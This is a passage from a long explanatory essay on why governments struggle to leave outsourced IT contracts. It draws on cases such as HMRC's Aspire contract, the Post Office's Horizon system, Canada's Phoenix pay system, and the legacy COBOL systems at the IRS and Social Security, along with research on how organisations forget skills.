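Leaving a supplier is expensive partly because of the contract. HMRC considered ending Aspire in 2015 but doubted it could afford the compensation. Risk is probably the larger reason, and the £700 million does not fully account for it. HMRC's systems collect more than £500 billion a year, so a botched handover that lost 0.1% of one year's tax would cost £500 million. That figure is only an illustration, but a risk of that size explains why HMRC put continuity first and accepted a smaller saving. A supplier that keeps a vital system running can charge more because the customer is afraid to change.

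HMRC also had to persuade Capgemini's staff to move. They knew the old systems, which made them attractive to other employers and hard to replace. On average they earned more than HMRC's own IT staff, although the packages were broadly similar once pensions were included. HMRC did not want to give them special terms inside the civil service, because staff in other departments might ask for the same. So in 2015 it set up a government-owned company, Revenue & Customs Digital Technology Services, which could offer higher basic pay and smaller pensions.

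The company's first 228 staff and contractors arrived in December 2015, and government reviewers judged the transfer a success. But Dearnley told MPs that about 27% of the people due to move had chosen not to. He described this as normal for the industry and lower than HMRC had expected. The new company could set its own pay scale, but the public sector's 1% cap on annual rises still applied, so its jobs would become less attractive if private sector pay grew faster.

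By April 2016 HMRC had filled 18 of 20 senior IT posts. A check on two thirds of its IT workforce found that staff still lacked, on average, a quarter of the skills their jobs required. Dearnley put the industry average at 29%. The exit programme needed around 240 people for the rest of that year, about 100 of them from the private sector. HMRC was hiring consultants and lawyers to help it depend less on outside firms. This work was temporary, but it added to the cost of leaving.

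### What happened to Aspire after 2016

In June 2016 Dearnley told MPs that HMRC had spent about £75 million on the exit and had already secured £320 million of benefits, 30% of the total it expected. He said that roughly four fifths of Aspire would finish in about 2017 and the rest by 2020. He called an extension beyond 2020 "a very low probability".

HMRC extended Capgemini's contract again in 2019. Computer Weekly's *HMRC extends contract with Capgemini but embeds flexibility* reports that the two extra years took the relationship to 18 years, compared with the ten in the original contract. HMRC said the new terms would keep important services running while it continued to spread work among more suppliers. By then it had broken up the single large contract and brought part of the work in-house, but it had missed both of its target dates for doing without Capgemini.

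It is unclear whether HMRC ever saved the promised £200 million a year. In March 2016 it measured the promised saving against total IT spending of £854 million in 2014-15, on a like-for-like basis. Computer Weekly, citing the National Audit Office, puts the cost of running HMRC's digital tax systems at £785 million in 2023-24, 18% more in real terms than in 2019-20. The £854 million and £785 million figures cover different work, and HMRC put many more services online in between, so the later accounts don't show whether it made the saving.

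HMRC also kept its ageing software when it left the contract. In 2018 it began a programme to repair or move old, unsupported systems, but the programme closed after delivering less than planned. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025) found that this kind of repair work was still taking longer and costing more than HMRC had expected. The £700 million covered ending the contract, and modernising the systems left behind was a separate cost.

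Breaking up large contracts can also create a new dependence. In *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025), Chad Bond of Zaizi, a smaller IT supplier, argued in an interview that departments had swapped reliance on the big contractors for reliance on a few cloud companies. They also had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves, without enough skilled people. Bond has an interest in this argument because his firm benefits when government buys from smaller companies. But HMRC had the same staffing problem, and a department that builds its services around one cloud company's tools will face a new cost if it leaves.

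### Who owns the equipment, the code and the data

A supplier's hold on a customer comes partly from what the supplier owns. To hand a computer system to someone else, the customer needs the equipment it runs on, the data in it, the right to use and change its code, and the design documents that explain how the parts fit together. Having three of the four may not be enough. For example, a department that owns its data but not the program that reads it may have millions of records that no other supplier can use.

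Contracts can divide these rights finely. Version 13 of Fujitsu's contract for Horizon, the Post Office's branch computer system, has separate clauses for data, physical assets, Fujitsu's intellectual property and the Post Office's intellectual property (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The clause on licences from Fujitsu and other firms is about 13 pages long.

The US Navy learned how much these rights mattered when its main network contract ran out. In 2000 it had hired EDS, which Capgemini later replaced at the Inland Revenue, to build and run the Navy Marine Corps Intranet (NMCI), one of the largest private networks in the world. The Navy paid a fee for each computer in use, and EDS, which Hewlett-Packard bought in 2008, owned the equipment. The Navy also lacked the rights to the network designs that a rival would have needed to take over.

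When the contract ended in 2010, the Navy was locked in because only Hewlett-Packard could keep its network running. It signed a "continuity of services" contract with the company, worth about $3.3 billion, which lasted until 2014. Most of that money paid for the extra years of service, so the $3.3 billion is not the cost of leaving. The deal also gave the Navy a way to acquire the equipment and a licence to use the designs. Once it had secured these rights, the Navy held a competition for the next contract. Hewlett-Packard won that too, in 2013, though the Navy by then had much more control over its network.

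### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office, a British state-owned company, did not own the core code of its Horizon accounting software, and the consequences went well beyond money. According to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*, the Post Office could not inspect the part that processed transactions, so it relied on Fujitsu's assurances that it worked. Horizon's records showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 branch managers for theft, fraud and false accounting. Many of them maintained that no money was missing and that the system was wrong. Parliament later overturned the convictions.

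Officials had foreseen the commercial risk. In May 1999 the Treasury told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the supplier, Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL, would not grant permanent licences for all the intellectual property. It warned that the rights might end up with another company, which could then "drive a costly settlement with the Post Office". The parties signed the contract two months later. A spokesperson for Blair told the BBC that Blair had taken the concerns seriously and that an independent panel had found the project viable.

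The Post Office decided in 2012 that it wanted another supplier. It considered buying the Horizon code or building a new system, and judged both too expensive. An attempt to replace Horizon with an IBM system collapsed in 2016, at a cost of £40 million. The Post Office then paid Fujitsu £107 million for at least four more years. By the BBC's count, it has spent more than £600 million on extensions since 2012. As with the Navy, that money also bought a working service, which the Post Office would have had to buy from some supplier anyway. The avoidable part is the difference between what Fujitsu charged and what a competing supplier would have charged, and nobody knows how large that was because there was no competition.

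The Post Office next tried to build a replacement itself. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that the budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion and that government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable". The Post Office has since abandoned the project and turned to two outside contracts, one of them worth £322.8 million over five years, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

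By this time the Post Office had a licence to Horizon's code, which it had bought for £10 million in 2023. The BBC could not establish whether the licence covered the core system. Jason Coyne, an IT expert who was among the first to identify flaws in Horizon, called the price "cheap - because who else would buy it?"

Fujitsu could have asked for far more. The code was worth little to anyone else, but it could have saved the Post Office the hundreds of millions of pounds that a system built from scratch might cost. The price was probably low because Fujitsu was increasingly unwilling to stay. Computer Weekly reported that Fujitsu would continue only if the Post Office had a convincing plan to replace Horizon. Hold-up happens only when a supplier wants to keep the customer, or at least wants the customer's money more than it wants to end the contract.

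The licence did not make it easy to leave. In November 2025 the Post Office bought another year from Fujitsu, to March 2027, for £41 million. The Post Office's notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), describes Horizon as a complex old system in outdated programming languages, combining five kinds of business, from banking to mail. It says it would not be possible "to simply hand this system over to another supplier", and warns of disrupted services, trouble moving data, the cost of running two systems at once and the loss of know-how. The extension brought the contract's total value to £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original £846.7 million given in the notice.

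The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties. Procurement rules let it extend the contract without a competition only if changing supplier was impractical for technical or economic reasons. It was already looking for a firm to take over Horizon, and its immediate difficulty was that none could be ready by March 2026.

Accenture signed the takeover contract in June 2026 and will run the existing Horizon system while it helps to build the replacement. It needs more than the code to do this, and the Post Office's *Horizon replacement programme supplier decision update* refers to transferring "the knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu. In August, the Post Office announced in *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* that it had signed the remaining contracts, but it was still working out the timetable. Its November notice had allowed for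 a further extension of six to twelve months, which could keep Fujitsu involved until early 2028, about 16 years after the Post Office decided to look for another supplier.

Changing supplier, as the Post Office is doing with Accenture, is the mildest way to reverse outsourcing. The Post Office had tried to go further by building and running its own system, but gave up. If the handover goes well, it will still depend on an outside firm. But Accenture won a competition for the work, and the Post Office wrote the contract after 25 years' experience of what the first one lacked.

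### Why the DVLA found it easier

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which keeps Britain's records of drivers and vehicles, took back its IT from IBM and Fujitsu in 2015. Civil Service World's *Renationalising outsourced services could improve quality and reliability, think tank says* reports a saving of £60 million, citing the Institute for Government. It does not specify the period or deduct the cost of the move. But the agency's accounts show a 19% fall in spending, which also suggests a saving.

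The agency's circumstances were easier than HMRC's in several ways. Its contract had ended, so it did not need the suppliers' permission to take services back early and had no compensation to pay. HMRC gave up much of its original plan in order to get that permission.

The DVLA's task was also much smaller. It took on about 300 of the suppliers' staff, a tenth of the number in HMRC's first plan. These staff had worked alongside the agency at its base in Swansea, so they could change employer without moving house. They brought their knowledge of the systems with them. The Post Office had no comparable group of Fujitsu staff to take on when it set out to build its own system.

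Finally, the DVLA took over its systems before replacing them. Its own staff kept the old software running, then modernised it in stages. The Post Office spent years trying to replace Horizon outright before it hired a firm to take over the existing system as a first step. The DVLA's approach makes the handover less risky, but it leaves the agency with old software to maintain.

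## How does a government lose the expertise to do the work itself?

The DVLA could take over its IT because people who already knew the systems transferred to it with the work. If a government waits longer, those people may have retired or moved on, and its own staff may no longer be able to tell whether a supplier's advice is sound. Governments usually lose this expertise without deciding to, through a series of staffing decisions that each made sense at the time.

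### From doing the work to managing a contract

When the hypothetical benefits office first outsources its housing claims, most of its caseworkers and programmers transfer to the contractor, which needs them. The office keeps a dozen experienced people to manage the contract. This works well for a few years, because they have decided thousands of claims themselves and notice when the contractor's reports don't make sense.

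The office has also stopped recruiting caseworkers, since it has no claims for them to decide, and so it no longer develops experienced staff. The twelve spend their days on invoices, performance figures and meetings, and their knowledge of the work goes out of date. When they leave, the office replaces them with people who have managed other contracts but have never decided a claim.

Ten years later, the contractor asks for £2 million and nine months to adapt its program to a new housing rule. One of the original twelve might have guessed that a small team could do it in six weeks. Their successors can ask for a discount or pay consultants to assess the price, but they cannot judge it themselves or say what taking the work back would involve.

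Margetts and Dunleavy describe how this affected British departments. By 2009 the Department for Work and Pensions conducted only 0.5% of its dealings with the public online, although more than half of the people it served had broadband. Before 2010 many officials had no internet access at work because departments struggled to provide it under their big IT contracts. These officials could look at their own department's online services only at home. An official who has never used a service will struggle to tell a supplier what is wrong with it.

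In earlier research on seven countries, Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues found that digital government made less progress where large IT firms had disproportionate power over their customers. That fits the account above, but the cause could also run the other way, because a department already weak at IT would be more likely to sign a contract that left the supplier in charge. European countries that kept their contracts small avoided the continual weakening of in-house skills that Margetts and Dunleavy found in Britain and the United States.

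### How fast an organisation forgets

Economists have tried to measure how quickly an organisation loses skill when it stops practising. Their standard model of organisational forgetting is one line long:

*experience next year = r × experience this year + work done this year*

Experience here means past work, such as claims decided or aircraft built, with older work counting for less. The retention rate, *r*, is the fraction of experience that survives from one year to the next. If *r* is 1, an organisation's experience is the total of all its past work. If *r* is below 1 and the work stops, experience shrinks by the same proportion every year.

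The best-known estimate of *r* comes from *Learning and Forgetting*, in which the economist C. Lanier Benkard used Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each L-1011, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. At first the hours per plane fell, as in an ordinary learning curve, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours rose again, which should not happen if a firm only learns.

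Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company laid off workers in the low years. Benkard found that a learning curve that let experience fade over time explained more than three quarters of the variation that a simple learning curve had not. His preferred estimate was that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. He also estimated that doubling the firm's experience cut the labour needed for a plane by about 35%.

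Suppose the same numbers held for a team of caseworkers who decided a steady number of claims each year, stopped for five years, and then returned to their old workload.

| | Experience, compared with the start | Hours needed per claim, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before stopping | 100% | 1.0 |
| After one idle year | 61% | 1.4 |
| After three idle years | 23% | 2.5 |
| After five idle years | 9% | 4.7 |
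| One year after restarting | 44% | 1.7 |
| Three years after restarting | 79% | 1.2 |
| Five years after restarting | 92% | 1.1 |

The last three rows are based on the optimistic assumption that the team handles its full workload from the first day, when each claim takes nearly five times as long as it used to. An office that could not hire several times its normal staff would have to start with fewer claims, and would relearn more slowly.

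The work may also have changed while it was outsourced. Benkard found that when Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 airliner, experience building the original counted for only about 70% as much on the new one, even though the same plants built both. In a benefits office that takes back claims processing after five years of new rules, the staff's earlier experience would also count for less.

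### Whether the factory figures apply to offices

That table is too uncertain to budget from, because researchers dispute the retention rate even for factories. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the formula in a 1990 study of American shipyards in the Second World War, and their results implied even faster forgetting than Benkard's. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. He found much slower forgetting, and possibly none.

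Economists have also challenged the L-1011 result. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival McDonnell Douglas. They argued that most of the rise in costs came from parts shortages, strikes and taking parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. After strikes at both companies, costs soon returned to normal.

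The strikes are weak evidence about what happens to a government that outsources, because the workers came back, and managers and supervisors had stayed and worked on the production line. If anything, the strikes suggest that an organisation can survive an interruption when it keeps a core of people who know the job.

There is little evidence from office work, and it is mixed. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project records from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. This may be because engineers write more down than aircraft assemblers do. But the firm was in business throughout, so the result applies better to a government that keeps doing some of the work than to one that has stopped.

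The laboratory study *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* is less reassuring. Paid volunteers learned two tasks over four to eight hours and returned up to 114 days later to repeat them. They lost little of a continuous physical skill, the kind used in riding a bicycle, but much of a task made up of separate steps, the kind involved in operating a computer. Processing a tax return or a benefit claim is mostly the second kind of task. But the volunteers were beginners, and someone who has done a job for 20 years may retain the skill much better.

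The result depends heavily on the rate of forgetting. If an office kept 90% of its experience each year rather than 61%, it would still have 59% after five idle years, and a claim would take 1.4 times as long instead of 4.7 times.

For outsourced work, though, the gradual loss may be the smaller problem. Lockheed lost experience through layoffs and a union agreement under which a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. A government that outsources a service can transfer nearly the whole team in one day. If the people who leave have 90% of the experience, the office starts with 10%, whatever the retention rate. How much of the rest it can get back depends on whether those people would return.

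### Canada cuts its pay advisers

In the 2000s the Canadian government ran its payroll on a 40-year-old computer system, with about 2,000 pay advisers working in 101 departments and agencies. The advisers entered promotions, overtime and parental leave, answered questions and corrected mistakes. The system was failing, and many advisers were leaving. In 2009 the government decided to deal with both problems by buying new software, which it called Phoenix, and moving the pay work of 46 departments to one centre in Miramichi, a small city in New Brunswick.

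This was mostly a reorganisation rather than outsourcing. IBM had the contract to help design and build the software, but the advisers in Miramichi were public employees. The case is relevant here because the government gave up experienced staff, believing that software would do much of their work.

According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government abolished about 1,200 adviser posts in the 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff in Miramichi. Each new adviser would have to do the work of 2.6 previous ones. The other 55 departments kept their advisers, about 800 people. The government expected the whole programme to cost $310 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars) and to save about $70 million a year, largely through the job cuts and the automation that was supposed to make them possible.

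The Phoenix software had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules, many of them from the at least 105 collective agreements the government had signed with its unions. In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 important functions instead of asking for more money, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). These functions included processing retroactive pay and automatically calculating some extra pay for staff standing in for a superior.

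In June 2015 they also cancelled the pilot, the main check on whether Phoenix worked, because the software had major defects that they had no time to fix without delaying the launch. The pilot would have let them try Phoenix in one department while the old system still paid everybody. They never tested Phoenix as a whole. The auditors later looked at 111 of the 984 functions that should have been ready, and found 30 missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had tested them again.

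Phoenix went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 that April. Within months, staff reported being paid too much, too little or nothing. The auditors counted the requests waiting at Miramichi, which ranged from changes of address to missing salaries.

| Date | Requests waiting | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016, just before the launch | 95,589 | 35,912 |
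| April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

By then overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million. On one payday in April 2017, 51% of employees had an error in their pay, up from 30% a year earlier. The responsible department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it.

The government could not easily go back. Its contingency plan, which it finished less than two weeks before the launch, mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working. Nobody had planned for Phoenix to run every fortnight but pay people the wrong amount. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problems.

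So the government began to rebuild the workforce it had cut. *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a set of briefing papers from Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs federal pay, mentions hiring and training more advisers, expanding the support service and making emergency salary advances. New advisers had to learn the pay rules and a faulty system while hundreds of thousands of requests were waiting.

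### How much was due to the staff cuts

The clearest sign that the cuts did harm is that the backlog grew before the launch. The centre had finished hiring by January 2015. Over the next year, while the old software was still running, the number of waiting requests more than doubled. Some of that increase came from existing work that departments were still sending to Miramichi, rather than from the cuts.

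In the year before the launch, the backlog grew by about 4,500 requests a month. At that rate, it would have grown by some 76,000 over the 17 months to June 2017, but it grew by almost 400,000. By this rough estimate, the staff cuts and the move explain about a fifth of the growth, and Phoenix explains the rest.

Errors also increased across all departments, including the 55 that had kept their own advisers, where the cuts cannot have been the main cause. The missing functions were a direct cause. In April 2017, for instance, the government owed many employees back pay under new union agreements, and the Miramichi centre had to process almost 40% of the pay increases by hand. The Auditor General of Canada concluded that removing functions such as retroactive pay had increased errors and the backlog, and called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

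A fifth probably understates the staff cuts' share, because the cuts also made the software's failures much harder to handle. Previously, an adviser in the employee's own department could enter a correction. After the change, the 46 departments had no direct access to the pay system, so their employees had to wait for the pay centre in Miramichi to make corrections. If 1,200 advisers had still been in place, Phoenix would have made many of the same mistakes, but the government could have corrected them faster.

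In a review commissioned by the government, the consultancy Goss Gilroy also blamed both. *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* drew mainly on consultations with public servants in 2017 and was not an audit. According to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, the review concluded, among other things, that the project reduced capacity too early and launched before it was ready. The deputy minister now responsible for pay told MPs in May 2026 that the government had underestimated the difficulty of making both changes at once.

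The timing of the cuts mattered more than their size. If the government had run Phoenix alongside the old system for a year, with all its advisers in place, it would have learned which functions were missing while it still had people to do the work. Paying 1,200 advisers for that extra year would have delayed most of a $70 million saving, but it might have prevented a large part of a much bigger loss.

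### What Phoenix has cost

Estimates of the total cost are about $5 billion, though they overlap and don't all cover the same expenses. Alex Benay, then the senior official in charge of the replacement, put the cost of processing the backlog of errors at about $5.1 billion, according to a June 2025 report on infotel.ca, a Canadian news site. Canadian Press (2026) gives about $5 billion for launching and fixing the system. *Ten years after Phoenix*, by PIPSC, a union that represents many federal professionals, counts nearly $5 billion spent responding to the failures since 2017. The government once expected to save $70 million a year, and at that rate it would take about 71 years to cover $5 billion.

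Ten years after the launch, people still do most of the work. In the month to 25 March 2026, the Miramichi centre processed 79,000 requests by hand and 25,000 automatically. It had 206,000 still to process, 92,000 of them more than a year old. That total was 65% below the January 2018 peak, according to the Public Services and Procurement Canada papers.

The department also reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. Both figures can be true, because if 1.6% of payments are wrong and the errors fall at random, about a third of employees will have at least one error in a year of 26 paydays. Roughly two thirds of the errors the auditors examined came from data entry mistakes and one third from delays, so better software alone would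 not remove them.

The government is replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial system that should also replace more than 30 separate personnel systems. In 2025 it signed a ten-year contract worth $350.6 million, but the preliminary estimate for the whole project is $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on moving to the new system. Global News reports that the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, called the estimate "rough" and expected the real cost to be higher. The department has until December 2026 to produce a detailed estimate if it wants more than the $565.9 million it has already received.

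Three organisations, including the department that runs pay, will move first, in 2027–28. In January 2026 the government brought the date for moving everybody forward from 2034 to March 2031, partly to spend fewer years paying for two systems. The auditors warned that this leaves less time to test Dayforce and clear the backlog, and errors in any requests still unprocessed by then could carry over into the new system.

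The government has also not yet followed one of the Phoenix reviews' strongest recommendations, which was to simplify the pay rules first. By September 2025 it had proposed to the unions only one of the simplifications it identified in 2022, and had not reached agreement. It is therefore paying for additions to Dayforce to handle the old rules. Dayforce is due to have nine of these, compared with hundreds in Phoenix.

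### Technical skills in government now

Just as Canada was short of people who understood pay, much of government is short of people who understand software, including among officials senior enough to decide what to buy. Margetts and Dunleavy cite a 2023 report by Britain's National Audit Office, which found that generalist leaders without the necessary expertise had been making the decisions about digital change. In 2021 the same office described a "consistent pattern of underperformance" in government digital strategies over 25 years. A shortage among senior officials is particularly hard to correct, because the people who would have to recognise it lack the knowledge to do so.

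Thousands of technologists left the US federal government in the turbulent period before July 2026, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*. The government's chief information officer also resigned that month to return to Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to the government.

The number of departures doesn't measure how much expertise was lost. Losing ten people who maintained a website matters less than losing the only two who understood a payment system, and some of the thousands may have been working on projects the government no longer wanted. But departures on this scale are closer to the sudden loss that follows a transfer to a contractor than to the slow forgetting in the economists' formula. If the government later needs the same skills, it will have to recruit people who have them or buy them from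 suppliers, some of whom may employ its former staff.

### What it takes to rebuild

The quickest way to rebuild a team is to hire people who already know the work, as the DVLA did. That depends on pay, which made it hard for HMRC to recruit its suppliers' staff. Hiring them is easier for governments that bring a service back soon after outsourcing it, because more of the original staff are still working and some may still work for the supplier.

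Once those people have gone, the government has to train new ones, and more money speeds this up only to a point. In the formula, experience grows only when the organisation does the work. If a department hires 50 good engineers to supervise a contractor, its supervision improves, but it does not start to relearn how to build or run the system. It would do better to take back one small service first and let the engineers run it. At Benkard's retention rate, a team that starts from almost nothing needs about three years of full practice to recover four fifths of its former experience. An office could need more or less time, but a plan that allows six months is probably unrealistic.

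Leadership is harder to measure, and much of the evidence comes from failures. Three successive deputy ministers were responsible for Phoenix during its seven years of development, so none of them oversaw it from the first proposal to the launch. The executives below them knew about many of the defects and went ahead. Canada has since put a single sponsor in charge of the replacement. In their 2017 report, the Canadian auditors cited Queensland Health, an Australian public health service that had resolved its own pay problems with the help of clear governance.

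In Britain and the United States, political leaders took technical skill seriously only after public failures exposed the weakness of government IT. Margetts and Dunleavy describe how politicians then brought in experts and working methods from Silicon Valley. The newcomers helped reduce the old IT contractors' influence, but the contractors kept much of their business because the old systems were still running and departments needed somebody who could maintain them.

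## Why is old government software hard to take over even when the state owns it?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps every individual's tax account in a system that dates from 1962. It has spent billions of dollars on modernisation but still depends on that system. Replacing it was difficult because few people understood the code well enough. Unlike the Post Office with Horizon, the IRS did not need a supplier's permission to change the code.

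### What a COBOL system is

COBOL's designers wanted both managers and programmers to be able to read it, so an instruction such as SUBTRACT TAX FROM PAY does what it appears to do. The language also calculates in exact decimals, which suits calculations involving money.

A government COBOL system usually consists of hundreds of programs that run in a fixed order, often overnight. One reads the day's claims, the next checks them, another works out each award, and a later one writes a file of payments for the bank. The programs pass data to each other in files and identify each item by its position in the line, so characters 41 to 46 of every line might be a date of birth. Any other computer that reads those files relies on the same positions.

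Some of the oldest systems also use assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one operation on a particular kind of processor. Assembly language is much harder to read than COBOL. Route Fifty's *IRS faces its chief nemesis* (2001) described the main IRS system as an assembly-language program that updated taxpayers' records once a week and still needed processing centres to exchange tapes.

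Age alone is less of a problem than it sounds. A competent programmer can learn COBOL in a few months, and IBM still sells mainframes that run it. In 2019 GAO identified the ten federal systems most in need of modernisation. GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023) gives their ages as about 8 to 51 years, so even a fairly new system can be among those most in need of modernisation.

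The bigger problem is that the code may be the only complete record of how an agency applies the law. Legislators change the rules, courts add exceptions, and programmers add code for each change. Other systems come to rely on the program's output, including its odd results. The agency also can't stop paying people for six months while engineers work out how the program works.

### How a program loses the reason for a rule

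A benefits office might have written its own COBOL program in the 1970s. If the government then cut a housing allowance by £3.20 a week in 1988, but promised that existing claimants would not lose money, a programmer would have to make the program keep paying them the £3.20.

The claim record has no room for a new "protected" mark, so she puts these people in category 7, which is left over from a closed scheme. She then writes an instruction to add £3.20 if the category is 7 and the claim began before 11 April 1988. She explains this in a memo.

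The program stores dates as six digits with the year first, so 11 April 1988 is 880411. In 1999 the office fixes its two-digit years to prepare for 2000 but misses this line. The mistake does no harm at first, because every claim in category 7 is old.

In 2011 the office needs a category for people moving over from another benefit, and it reuses category 7 because hardly anyone is left in it. The program stores dates as a two-digit year, month and day, so a claim that starts on 15 June 2011 becomes 110615. Because that number is smaller than 880411, the program treats the claim as if it started before 11 April 1988 and adds £3.20. Meanwhile, another department has begun to read the category from the nightly file and gives everyone in category 7 a discount on fuel.

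By 2026 the programmer has retired and the memo is lost. About 400 of the original claimants still receive the £3.20, and so do 6,000 newer claimants who were never promised it. The overpayment is about £1 million a year.

A new programmer can read the instruction in a minute, but she can't learn from it what the £3.20 is for or who was meant to get it. If she deletes it, the office breaks its promise to 400 people. If she moves the newer claimants to a category of their own, they lose their fuel discount. A real system may contain thousands of instructions like this one, and the reasons for them are often unwritten and known only to a few people close to retirement.

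### The Individual Master File

The IRS's Individual Master File dates from 1962. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), virtually all the agency's other information systems depend directly or indirectly on the file's output. The IRS collects more than $4.9 trillion in taxes a year and pays out more than $640 billion in refunds.

A timeline in the federal technology magazine FCW (2016) records that in 1997 the IRS admitted to wasting $4 billion on its modernisation efforts generally, not just on this system. The agency then began a replacement, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), which engineers would write and test in small pieces. CADE could update accounts daily instead of weekly, but it needed taxpayers' histories, which were still in the old system. The IRS abandoned the effort in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must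 Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*.

The IRS started again the same year with CADE 2. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion on replacing the Master File and expected to finish in fiscal year 2028. One major milestone had slipped nine years, from 2014 to 2023. GAO found that the agency had repeatedly revised the programme's cost, schedule and scope.

Much of the work was converting assembly code to Java, a widely used modern language. Poor supervision doesn't seem to explain all of the delay. Tax Notes' *IRS Properly Monitoring Code Conversion Project, TIGTA Says* reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general audited the project and found that the IRS was monitoring it properly.

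By 2024 the IRS was considering switching to the new processing engine, but it decided to wait until after the 2025 tax season. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports the potential cost of waiting. Even the full $70 million is only about 0.01% of a year's refunds, so the delay was worth the money if it avoided even a small risk of paying refunds late or wrongly. An agency that can switch systems only between tax seasons will also lose most of a year whenever it misses its date.

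The engine has been running in production since mid-2025, according to the *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. This is progress on the hardest part of the system, but the plan lists more assembly programs to convert in 2026 and 2027. The IRS also paused its whole modernisation portfolio in March 2025 to reconsider its priorities, and later drafted nine initiatives to replace its 23 programmes. GAO urged it to consider how much of the finished work it could still use.

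The agency is also losing the people who can read the old code. According to its investment plan, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, and the employees who know them are eligible to retire. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that the IRS lost more than 2,600 IT staff, or 31%, in 2025. The Treasury's inspector general warned that the agency might be unable to update its return-processing systems for the 2026 tax season, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

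### Social Security's 60 million lines

The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, has been trying to modernise for longer than CADE has existed. According to its inspector general (SSA OIG), it told Congress in 1982 that its services might be seriously disrupted without a major upgrade.

The agency then made its software harder to take over by building its own database system, called MADAM, in COBOL and assembly language in the 1980s. Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, which reprints a WIRED article, reports that the agency has not substantially updated its core systems since then. A programmer hired from a bank may know COBOL well but will never have used MADAM. MADAM is what economists call a specific asset, although no supplier owns it.

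The inspector general counted more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2010. The same figure appears in accounts from 2016 and 2025, so either the amount has barely changed or nobody has recounted it. *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail*, written by a group of current and former federal technologists and published in The Jackpot, adds that the agency has more than 4,000 technical systems and that it is unclear how many involve COBOL.

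Estimates of how long it would take to replace the Social Security Administration's software have ranged from months to five years. In 2017 the agency expected to need five years, but it paused the project during the pandemic, according to Fast Feed's *What could possibly go wrong?*. In March 2025, DOGE was reportedly planning to do it in months, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025). Shortly afterwards, Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles*, citing Bloomberg, reported a three-year plan that would use AI and cost $1 billion.

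The DOGE plan did not quickly fix the Social Security Administration's old software. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), dozens of insiders and the agency's former acting head say that DOGE ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed.

### Did COBOL cause the unemployment failures of 2020?

When the pandemic closed American businesses in March 2020, new unemployment claims rose within weeks from under 300,000 a week to more than 6 million. State websites crashed, phone lines jammed, and many people waited months for money. In April the governor of New Jersey, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew the programming language COBOL, and COBOL became the popular explanation for the failures.

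New Jersey's breakdowns probably started in the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java, rather than in the COBOL programs behind it. The historian Mar Hicks wrote in a 2020 essay, "Built to Last", that the website broke down while the COBOL programs kept processing the claims that reached them.

Modern systems can fail too. Florida replaced its old system with CONNECT, which opened in 2013 after the state had spent about $77 million on it. In 2020, CONNECT failed so badly that officials went back to accepting paper forms.

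There is some evidence that COBOL causes problems. In "COBOLing Together UI Benefits", the economist Michael Navarrete found that card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in states that still used COBOL for unemployment benefits than in other states. Delays in paying benefits also rose more in the COBOL states. His method accounts for permanent differences between states, but it can't fully separate the effect of COBOL from that of other weaknesses that would appear only under heavy demand, such as a small call centre or a website built for a few thousand visitors. States that had not replaced their software may have neglected those things as well.

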